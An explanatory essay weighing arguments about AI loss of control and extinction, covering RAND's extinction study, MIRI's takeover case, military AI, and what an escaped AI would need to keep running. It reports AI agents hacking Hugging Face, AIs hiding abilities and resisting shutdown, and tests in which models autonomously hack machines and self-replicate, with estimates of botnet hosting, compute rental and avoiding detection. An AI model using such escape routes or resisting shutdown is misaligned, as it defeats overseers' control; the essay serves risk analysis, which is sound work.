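Narayanan and Kapoor revised their position in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in their newsletter, they say they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They now call cyberattacks an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously, and they think better agents could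 plausibly upset the balance between offence and defence.

They believe that much of the original argument has held up. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm, which fits the prediction that trouble will appear gradually. This is reasonable evidence about the agents of 2026 but poor evidence about agents that hide well, since any incidents nobody noticed are missing from the record.

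Cyberattacks weaken this argument more than a single exception might suggest. Slow adoption limits what hospitals, companies and armies hand over to AI, but hackers can attack them whether or not they have adopted it. Slowness can even hurt defenders, because an organisation that takes years to put AI into its weapons may also take years to fix its vulnerable computers. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues that AI gives a large but short-lived advantage to whoever moves first in attacking or repairing software. He thinks the security establishment is content to react.

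### RAND's study of human extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, asked whether an AI that was trying to kill every human could succeed. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

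Vermeer's team examined three methods, starting with nuclear war. They thought some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions couldn't reach everyone directly. Fires in the places with the most fuel would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

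They judged engineered disease a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. But they concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly 100%, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The AI's main difficulty would be infecting communities that isolated themselves, or killing them in some other way.

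People could survive ordinary climate change by moving, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. An AI would have to organise their production while evading international monitoring.

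Vermeer says an AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt it as a goal, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans for long enough, and keep operating after society had collapsed. His team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. He also says someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

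RAND therefore found extinction very hard to bring about but did not rule it out. It set a high bar by counting only the death of every human, and did not estimate how likely an AI was to try. Parts of its reasoning also depend on present conditions. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports RAND's view that AI can't cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present" because of safeguards in the command systems. That could change if governments put AI into the chain of decisions or an AI gained unauthorised access. In RAND's disease scenario, humans still oversaw and carried out the attack.

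The difficulty of reaching the last isolated communities is an example of the flat top of Barak's S-curve. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control could keep trying for as long as it liked. It could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a few people make weapons under some pretext. This is hard to dispute if the AI is already in control, and an island that survived the first plague would be safe only for a while. But the reply assumes the takeover, which Steckler thinks is unlikely.

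### When multiplying small chances misleads

Steckler accepts that no single obstacle is insurmountable. His claim is that an AI would have to overcome many of them, and that the unlikelihood compounds. RAND's four requirements have the same structure. If a plan has $n$ steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

With seven steps at 50% each, $P$ is less than 1%. The formula is correct only if each $p$ is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. People who estimate each step separately and then multiply treat the steps as independent, which can make $P$ far too small.

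Suppose a takeover needs five steps. There is a 20% chance that the AI is extremely capable and succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and an 80% chance that it is much weaker and succeeds at each step 10% of the time. The overall chance of success at any one step is then 27%. Treating the steps as independent and multiplying gives about a 0.14% chance that all five succeed. The true chance is about 15%, roughly a hundred times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the AI is extremely capable. The numbers are invented, but the link between the steps is realistic. An AI that can talk officials into helping it is probably also good at hiding its plans, and both abilities would help it get hold of physical systems.

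This makes Steckler's argument much stronger against an AI somewhat better than today's than against a superintelligence. He expects readers to dismiss each obstacle as one an all-powerful AI could overcome, and he answers that the obstacles have to be taken together. But that doesn't help much if one cause could remove most of them. His routes to power are also alternatives, so an AI needs only one to work, and it might combine them. If each of the three had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 14%.

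An AI's chances also depend on how often it can retry. A plan with a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. However, the attempts would be independent only if nobody learned from the failures. An AI can try thousands of passwords without much consequence, but a failed attempt to seize an air base would put every government on alert, and the AI would probably lose many of its machines. Steckler expects the world to become more aware of AI risks in the time an AI would need to overcome the physical obstacles. So an AI could retry quiet, low-risk steps almost without limit, whereas it might get only one or two attempts at the military steps.

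Steckler gives no probabilities, which is probably wise. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* page lists a 2024 essay called *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If that claim is right, it applies to very low estimates as much as to high ones.

### Armies that rely more on AI

Steckler's case for the first route depends heavily on armies continuing to keep people in charge of their weapons. His own Carnegie paper contains evidence both for and against this. The Pentagon has directed the armed forces to become "AI-first". Its Maven system, which helps staff find targets, used image recognition to raise the number they could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. That number reached 5,000 after the military added Anthropic's Claude. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets.

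Steckler replies that finding targets faster hasn't changed how America fights or brought it strategic success. That is a fair answer to people who expect AI to win wars, but a misaligned system is still dangerous. An AI that only recommends targets can do a lot of damage if tired officers approve thousands of its recommendations a day.

He also thinks a total war with an equal opponent, such as China, would remove most of the barriers, though some technical and industrial ones would remain. In peacetime he wants the Pentagon to accept more risk and build and adopt useful systems faster, while preserving meaningful human authority over the use of force. In his October essay he treats the slowness as a reason a takeover is unlikely, but in August he was trying to reduce some of it.

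Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that competition may push people out of military decisions even if no army wants that. He asks what an AI would have done in place of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of five American missiles was false. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons systems since the early 1980s. These weapons show that governments will let machines use force in some circumstances, though they don't give an AI control of an army.

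A misaligned superintelligence could also use civilian machines. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The AI would then avoid much of the manufacturing problem, because people would already have built the robots and put them in homes, warehouses and streets.

Faster science would also undermine the argument. An OpenAI paper on international security considers a century of military science happening in each decade. At that pace, before the last of twelve planned American submarines was first deployed, science would be fifty years past the point expected at the end of that submarine's service life. Keeping a submarine off the internet protects it from hackers, but not from much better detection methods. An AI would still have to get someone to build the new detector, so Steckler's industrial obstacles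 would apply. But it might need far fewer machines than his count of ships and tanks suggests.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Steckler is arguing about the overthrow of governments, and RAND about the death of every human, but a disaster can be enormous without being either. A hundred times the 140,000 deaths at Hiroshima would be 14 million, or about one in 570 people alive today. Vermeer's hypothetical pathogen that spares 800,000 people would kill almost 57,000 times as many as the Hiroshima bomb, yet by itself it wouldn't count as extinction. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports RAND's view that AI could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

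Steckler doesn't deny any of this. He writes that poorly controlled AI, especially in military settings, already poses large-scale threats well short of a takeover, and he wants safety advocates to focus on those. His example of the company's helicopters covers only the military. If an AI controlled the internet and the power grid, the helicopters might still fly, but hospitals, water systems and food deliveries would be badly disrupted.

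Some such disasters would do less damage than a nuclear weapon. According to the Associated Press story, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI agents working together might be able to seize the internet within months, using a network of hijacked machines, and that the damage could reach billions of dollars. Some experts in the story call a takeover of the entire internet far-fetched. Losing billions of dollars would be less serious than losing a city, unless the attacks also cut off power or water long enough to kill many people.

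The physical limits are strongest where an AI would have to build or capture things one at a time, such as drones, factories and bases. They are much weaker for disease. Someone has to make and release a pathogen, but it then reproduces in the people it infects, so the AI needs no factory to keep the outbreak going.

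## The case that the harm has no upper limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a loose superintelligence to multiply like a disease and to plan as it spreads. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it would kill every human. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's essay *The Problem*, which was published the same year and reviewed by both men, makes the case more briefly. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively.

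MIRI says that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would be a "global suicide bomb", killing its developer and everyone else at a time nobody could predict. If you know a real bomb's yield, you can estimate how much of a city it will destroy. But in MIRI's view, nothing you could measure about a superintelligence on the day it escaped would let you predict a limit to the damage short of everyone's death.

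Even sympathetic readers tend to be less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares. *The title is reasonable*, an online defence of their book, says only that the book's title is probably true. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* describes coming away from the book more worried but definitely not convinced. Kraus (2025) treats the matter as open in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

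### What limits a bomb and might not limit an AI

Unlike a bomb, which is destroyed when it explodes, a program can try another plan if one fails. MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue many ways of taking over at once, and only one has to work.

Unlike a bomb, an AI can copy itself wherever it finds suitable hardware, which makes it hard to say what "one AI" means. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, counts any amount of machinery as a single AI if it doesn't seriously compete with itself as it grows. By that definition, one loose superintelligence could be a million copies in a hundred countries, so a single bomb may be the wrong comparison.

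MIRI also thinks people underestimate how few doublings it takes to go from undetectable to everywhere. Suppose an AI had a one-gram machine that could copy itself from the materials around it. After 25 doublings, the copies would weigh about 34 tonnes, less than a large loaded lorry. After 49, or seven weeks at one doubling a day, they would outweigh all the people alive. Nobody has built such a machine, and bacteria, which do copy themselves, soon run out of food. The arithmetic shows how late people might notice this kind of growth, but it assumes the growth continues.

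A nuclear weapon's blast and heat follow the same rules whatever people do. By contrast, MIRI's example of the chess program Stockfish never stops trying to win but changes its plan as soon as an opponent blocks it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the world as a larger chess board on which machines may one day make better moves than people. MIRI thinks people would do worse against a superintelligence in the real world than against Stockfish at chess, because the real world offers so many moves that nobody would think of. But chess players start with equal pieces, and a strong player who starts with far too few will lose to a weaker one. An escaped AI might similarly start with very few resources.

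Nobody can overlook a nuclear explosion, but MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities and make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it could win. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is a small precedent for such concealment. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, describes how the worm made centrifuges spin until they failed while sending false readings to the monitoring systems. The breakdowns came slowly enough to look like normal wear. People designed that behaviour in advance, and security researchers eventually found the worm. A superintelligence would do its own planning, and could change the plan if someone came close to finding it.

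Waiting is risky for the AI, however. MIRI also argues that people would threaten any superintelligence because they could build a second one with different goals. The longer an AI stays hidden, the more likely it is that someone builds that rival, or that the developer replaces the AI with a newer model. The AI might therefore have to act before it was sure of winning, and a failed attempt would warn everyone.

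### Why almost any goal might lead to the same place

MIRI thinks an AI with a long-term goal would have a use for almost everything, whereas a bomb can't use more uranium after it explodes. Its simplest example is an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. To that AI, people in the way are obstacles, as a wall would be. It would resist being switched off or given a different goal, even if it had no fear of death, because either would leave the ball at the bottom. More energy, machines and influence would help it with this goal and with nearly any other.

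A misaligned superintelligence could kill people in three ways. It might take the land, water and energy they live on, or remove them as potential rivals. Or it might build so much machinery that the waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable, which MIRI thinks could happen within a few months. None of these requires the AI to hate people, and MIRI compares humanity to crabgrass on a construction site.

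This reasoning is strongest for goals that more resources would always help an AI achieve. An AI that wanted to finish one limited task and then do nothing would have much less reason to take over the planet. MIRI answers that being good at long, difficult tasks is nearly the same as pursuing a goal stubbornly, and that companies are trying to build AIs like that. It says OpenAI's o1 model, which did more planning than earlier models, also behaved more tenaciously. That is decent evidence that persistence comes with ability, but it doesn't show what share of possible goals are unlimited. MIRI supports its claim about "most" goals only with argument.

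Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence might prefer trade to conquest, because under the law of comparative advantage even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with someone weaker. MIRI replies that the law breaks down when one side gains more by overpowering the other. After the invention of the car, people replaced horses instead of continuing to trade with them, and turned many of the surplus horses into glue.

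The law scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think the outcome depends partly on the law. They argue in the Virginia Law Review (2026) that humans and advanced AIs are currently in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does. For example, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1 to each, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves it with 0. Attacking is then always worth one point more, although both sides would prefer peace to war.

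Their proposed remedy is to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a summary of an earlier version of the article, explains that a right not to be needlessly harmed would do little because it wouldn't create trade. If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 5 in the example, neither side would gain by attacking first, as long as it trusted the other to keep the peace. But an AI that was certain to win might value victory at 10 and would then still attack. The proposal is most useful for AIs that might lose, and MIRI doesn't expect a superintelligence to be one.

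### The first critical try

After 1945 people could study what a nuclear weapon had done and change how they handled the next one. Yudkowsky argues that nobody may get that chance with superintelligence, because the first serious failure could be the last. He made the point in a 2022 list, *AGI Ruin*, and returned to it in a 2026 post, *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Someone discussing the post defined a critical try as an attempt that is likely to prevent any further attempts. Launching a superintelligence could be one, since it might kill the people who could launch another.

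Space missions are the usual comparison. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers can only approximate the conditions of a Mars landing until the craft enters the atmosphere. Engineers seem to have missed something with the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than a hundred million dollars. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post discussed Mars Observer, in which vapour built up for eleven months without any sensor detecting it. Adler notes that rocket scientists at least have precise engineering to rely on.

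With AI, the untested condition is the power to take over. MIRI says you can't learn whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. An AI might behave well only because it couldn't win. A comment under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a gap between failures you can observe and learn from and a situation in which "failure kills the observer". According to the comment, gradual progress wouldn't remove the gap, because lessons learned before it would still have to hold after it.

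Several people who work on AI risk think this undervalues practice. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects to learn a lot from experiments and from trial and error. Sam Marks pointed out that AIs may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noted that people still learn from failures that don't end humanity. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had never denied any of this, but doubts that people will learn enough. France learned a great deal from the First World War, but its border fortifications, the Maginot Line, still failed to save it in 1940.

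That example is less discouraging than it looks. One commenter noticed that the German attack was also a single attempt, and it worked. Having only one try makes failure worse but not more likely. The likelihood depends on how hard the problem is and how well the preparations match it. Another commenter explained this in engineering terms, saying that a system is lost when it goes off course faster than its controllers can correct it. By that account, France misjudged how fast the Germans would advance and how fast it could mobilise. An AI might make both problems worse by acting faster than people can respond and by hiding how far off course it is.

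Even good knowledge of a danger may not be enough to prevent it. According to one commenter, at least two people had calculated, in classified reports, how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities thought the technical fix too expensive and wrote a prohibition into the manuals instead, but the control system didn't display the value operators needed to obey it.

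In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that did some crucial piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His argument also allows for escapes that people survive. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, everyone involved survived and could investigate. The argument applies to the first escape by a system that could defeat humanity, and MIRI says that point would be hard to predict. People could therefore contain several escapes, conclude that they were good at it, and then face one they couldn't contain.

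### Whether the lead would be large and sudden

MIRI thinks an escape becomes critical when one system is far ahead of everyone who might oppose it. It expects this to happen quickly because AIs will do more and more of the research that improves AI. It also thinks machines rarely stay at the human level for long. In Go, programs went in a single year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Go favours such fast progress because it has fixed rules and a program can play itself millions of times. Barak and Buterin expect rivals to be close behind, as the section on stronger defenders described.

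The book's supplement calls it a "hard call" whether one dominant AI would emerge, and offers a second argument that covers a world with several. Superintelligences might respect one another's property but not that of humans, just as farmers don't consider one another thieves for taking eggs from their own hens. The AIs might also inspect each other's minds to check that a deal was honest, or jointly build a new AI that all of them trusted, while people couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

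The weakest part of this argument is the idea that AIs could inspect one another. MIRI itself stresses that developers grow neural networks without understanding what happens inside them. AIs would have to solve that problem first, although the supplement suggests they might redesign themselves to be easier to check. If they couldn't check one another, they would have some of the same reasons for distrust that people have.

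*AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, argues that AIs would still pose a problem if they were only about as capable as humans. This argument doesn't assume one vastly superior mind, so it depends more on how many AIs there are and whether they work together, both of which Barak's comparison of compute tries to measure.

Gradual progress would give institutions time to respond to small problems before large ones, as they have with most technologies. Nielsen accepts that this usually works but thinks sudden jumps can catch even experts unprepared. Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives. His mistake doesn't show that AI will make such a jump. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complains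 that certain AI safety circles treat the arrival of superintelligence as an article of faith.

### How much more intelligence can buy

For the case where the AI's lead is large, MIRI asks readers to imagine at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do almost two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI expects them to win for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

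Thinking is only part of research, though, and MIRI acknowledges this. A car that is 100 times faster doesn't let you shop 100 times faster. If $f$ is the share of a project that consists of thinking, then speeding up the thinking 10,000 times speeds up the whole project by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/10{,}000}$$

The fast scientists would finish a ten-year project in two years if 80% of the original time was spent thinking and 20% waiting for experiments and construction. If thinking made up 99% of the time, they would need about 37 days. Exactly how fast they think hardly matters in either case, because almost all the remaining time is spent waiting.

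MIRI replies that clever planners can spend less time waiting for experiments. Designers of space probes rely on simulations and careful planning because each real test is slow and expensive, and a superintelligence could treat every project that way. It might also prefer to work with very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow much faster experiments than anything on a human scale. This is plausible where scientists already have good theories to simulate, but elsewhere someone would still have to do the experiments.

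A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI accused Yudkowsky of overstating what intelligence can do without data, and quoted his 2008 claim that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Yudkowsky didn't say it would prefer that theory to Newton's. For a falling apple the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, so no webcam could settle the question, however long the AI thought about it. Physicists needed telescopes and very accurate clocks to tell the theories apart.

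Greater intelligence brings diminishing returns when a problem requires new measurements. The returns diminish less when the information already exists but people haven't put it together, as with a flaw in published software. An AI might therefore find it far easier to break into the world's computers than to invent a new kind of weapon.

### Small forces that conquered larger societies

People who expect a superintelligence to win often point out that a small advantage has been enough before. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects many cases. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small expedition, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred Spaniards. Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom, used better ships and cannon to control sea routes from Africa to Southeast Asia. In 1066 a few thousand Normans and their allies defeated the army of a much larger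 kingdom at Hastings, then replaced most of its ruling class. The essay also includes rabbits in Australia and brown tree snakes in Guam, where a few arrivals with a local advantage overran the native species.

These victories had other causes besides skill. Cortés had allies among peoples the Aztecs had subjugated, and smallpox struck the Aztec capital during the war. Pizarro arrived during a civil war, after disease had weakened the population. The essay mentions most of this, though not the smallpox in Mexico.

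It is also a list of successes, so it can't show how often small expeditions failed. Some of its examples ended badly for the more capable side. Napoleon reorganised much of Europe before a huge coalition removed him, and Julius Caesar's opponents murdered him. People stopped both men, though it took extreme effort, as the essay says. MIRI warns against relying on analogies because it thinks familiar comparisons make people underestimate a new kind of threat. The same caution should apply to comparisons that make the threat look worse.

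Past conquerors' reliance on allies and disease doesn't rule out conquest by an AI. An AI could recruit people by paying, deceiving or threatening them, and it might be able to design a disease. The British East India Company is a useful precedent. It had traded in India for about 150 years before it ruled much territory, and it gained power through alliances and tax rights as well as battles. Like Cortés, it relied on existing divisions. These conquerors took advantage of favourable conditions, and none could have succeeded without them.

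### Whether an AI needs a hospitable environment

A hospitable environment is the set of outside conditions a threat needs to last and spread. For an AI, these include running computers, electricity and people to repair things. Those who expect unlimited harm argue that this dependence wouldn't protect anybody, because a capable planner can make, buy or steal what it lacks, or talk someone into providing it.

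One piece of evidence that an AI could persuade people to give it what it needs is an experiment Yudkowsky ran in 2002, which The Spectator describes in its review of his book with Soares. A person played an AI trapped in a box and had two hours to persuade a gatekeeper, by text, to let it out. The gatekeepers knew that the "AI" was dangerous and had nothing to offer them, yet at least two opened the box. The game had very few players, though, and the guards of a real system would have far more to lose. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts a more elaborate scenario from the book. A superintelligence releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures and give it what it needs. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one illustration among many possible ones.

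A strong form of the claim holds that nothing outside the AI limits the harm. Yudkowsky came close to it in *AGI Ruin*, where he pictured everybody on Earth suddenly falling over dead. The research group AI Impacts objects that an AI that killed everyone today would shut down too, because humans run the power plants it needs. The strong form is wrong about any AI that still depends on human workers. The book itself seems to allow for this, since The Spectator reports that a new superintelligence would probably need humans to let it work at first.

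An AI's need for humans could be temporary. In an interview with Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient" AI, which would have the factories, mines and robots to maintain itself and keep growing if all humans died. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes how this might happen without extreme intelligence. In its scenario, an AI gains power in one country through manipulation and human helpers, builds a large robot workforce there, and only then attacks everyone else. This AI needs a hospitable environment at every stage, and it must first find a country that will provide one.

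The weak form of the claim is that an AI could secure what it needs faster than people could deny it. In symbols, that is

$$t_{\text{secure}} < t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{deny}}$$

where $t_{\text{secure}}$ is the time the AI takes to become able to run without human help, $t_{\text{notice}}$ is the time before people realise what is happening, and $t_{\text{deny}}$ is the time they then take to cut it off. All three run from the moment of escape or discovery, and people can lengthen the first as well as shorten the others.

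Suppose the AI needs 18 months to become able to run without people. If people notice the problem after 12 months and take three more to cut the AI off, they finish in time. But they may be slow to act. Nielsen thinks it is unrealistic to say that people could simply turn such systems off, and asks whether anyone could do that to Facebook, even if it were harming society, given how many powerful interests depend on it. MIRI likewise expects economies to become so entangled with AI that shutting it down would be very expensive. If governments took nine months to agree on a shutdown, the AI would already be able to run without people.

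## What an escaped AI needs in order to keep running

An AI that needed 18 months to become able to run without people would have to spend that time on machines that people own, power and repair. It would need chips with enough memory, electricity, a network connection, money or stolen access, and somebody to fix whatever broke. MIRI expects a superintelligence to secure all of this faster than anyone could stop it. Its chances of doing so depend a lot on its size, because a large model can run in far fewer places than a small one.

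### Chips with enough memory

A language model is mainly a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training. The chips that run the model have to hold the whole list in memory, or the model becomes extremely slow. Some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. With a common form of compression that stores each parameter in 4 bits, 5 trillion parameters take up 2.5 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy would need at least 32 of these chips.

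Models of that size have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, similarly notes that a small number of providers host the few very large systems and have significant control over them. If a superintelligence is at least as big as today's largest models, this is the best evidence that it would need a hospitable environment. But 32 chips is a small order for a company that rents out computing power, and an AI with money and a false identity might look like any other customer.

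Small models can run in many more places. Meta released *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) in October for people who want an AI agent on their own computer. Its 30 billion parameters take up about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it fits on one graphics card. Anyone may download and modify it.

In the same month, Anthropic tested how basic the hardware running a model could be. According to Nolan, its researchers used 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 apiece. Each box had only 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so each ran a small part of it. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan commentary that quotes the company's post, gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

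Anthropic also estimated what a large number of such boxes could do together, using the example of Kimwolf, a botnet, or network of hijacked devices that criminals control remotely. Kimwolf infected more than 2 million devices. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study, a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the model, or one for every 15 boxes. The fleet's combined computing power would match at most about 40 H100s, only slightly more than one copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model would occupy.

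TV boxes are among the weakest computers in a home, though. A hijacked gaming computer might have a tenth of an H100's speed, so a botnet of 100,000 of them would match 10,000 H100s, 250 times as much as the Kimwolf-sized fleet. The estimate of 40 chips is a reasonable limit for cheap gadgets but not for all the hardware outside data centres.

The model size needed for a given ability also keeps falling. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, using data up to 2025, estimates that freely available models lag the best private ones by four to eight months. A superintelligence that started in a data centre might train smaller successors that could run elsewhere, though nobody knows how much of its ability they would keep.

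Some agents don't need their own copy of a model's weights. *personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that relies on somebody else's model for the hard thinking. Copying the text files is enough to copy the agent. The post suggests that such agents could be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses, but doesn't consider them a likely threat to humanity's existence. They depend more on outsiders than other AIs do, because the company that runs the model can cut them off.

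### Electricity, networks, money and repairs

A chip stops as soon as it loses power. An Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700 watts, so the 32 chips running one very large model could use about 22 kilowatts, nearly as much as 20 American homes use on average. Anyone who knows which building the chips are in can switch them off.

Home devices use electricity much less efficiently, but their use is harder to notice. If each TV box drew 5 watts, 2 million boxes would use 10 megawatts, about 350 times as much as the 40 H100s they match, but each owner would pay only a few dollars a year for the electricity.

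Copying a large model also creates a lot of network traffic. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, raised this problem about an experiment in which AI models copied an open model from one server to another. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he asks how much noise an AI would make by sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every machine it hacked. At 100 megabits a second, 100 gigabytes takes more than two hours to send and 2.5 terabytes takes more than two days. A model with 9 billion parameters, compressed to about 4.5 gigabytes, takes six minutes, and probably nobody would notice the transfer in a home that streams films.

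An AI that rents its chips also needs an income. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each chip, 32 chips would cost about $47,000 a month. The AI might earn the money, steal it or use someone else's account, but it would lose access to a stolen account once the owner noticed the charges.

Today's AI depends on human labour, but the people doing the work don't have to be willing helpers. As long as an escaped AI stays hidden, data-centre staff will replace failed parts on the machines it is using, just as they would for a paying customer. Once they discover it, they can unplug those machines.

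### Tests of self-replication

To keep running, an escaped AI would have to get hold of its own weights, find machines to run on, start a working copy there and keep it going. AISI built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests, to measure these abilities. The tests include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025.

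The models did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing time. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them, the abilities an AI would need most after an escape. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, that models still couldn't reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers. In one laboratory study, researchers gave a model code and weights that they presented as its own, and it copied them to new servers. Bengio and colleagues thought a large gap remained between such demonstrations and robust persistence.

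AISI's tasks are simplified, and it warns that success on them doesn't guarantee success in the real world. It also had no evidence of models trying to replicate without instructions. But a moderate success rate on single steps isn't very reassuring if failed attempts go unnoticed. If four steps each worked 60% of the time, independently, the whole sequence would work about 13% of the time, and five tries would give about a 50% chance of at least one success.

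Three months after the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the AI safety group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. In its experiment, which Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an AI agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and start a working copy of a model there. The results varied widely:

| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Success rate |
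|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, on one data-centre chip | itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0% |

The Claude and GPT models installed Alibaba's open-weight Qwen because their own weights aren't public, as Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* explains. This showed that they could spread another AI, not that they could escape. A Qwen model, however, copied itself across four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers stopped it after three stages, while the last copy was still working.

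Each stage took about 54 minutes. If every copy kept making another at that rate, one copy could become more than 100 million within a day, but there aren't 100 million vulnerable computers with the right chip. A hospitable environment is one that has enough of these computers, and Palisade created one by preparing the targets. O'Reilly likened many such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much worse results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

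Anthropic's October study tested the opposite arrangement, using devices that were easy to break into but hard to run a model on. Its researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted an AI worm, a program that copies itself between computers, on one of them. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Freedom Bunker reports that GLM-5.2 was too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each one.

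Smaller models could do individual steps but couldn't complete the whole sequence. One 9-billion-parameter model got better at setting up a model on new hardware when each copy left notes for later ones. Its success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. Anthropic expects a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate.

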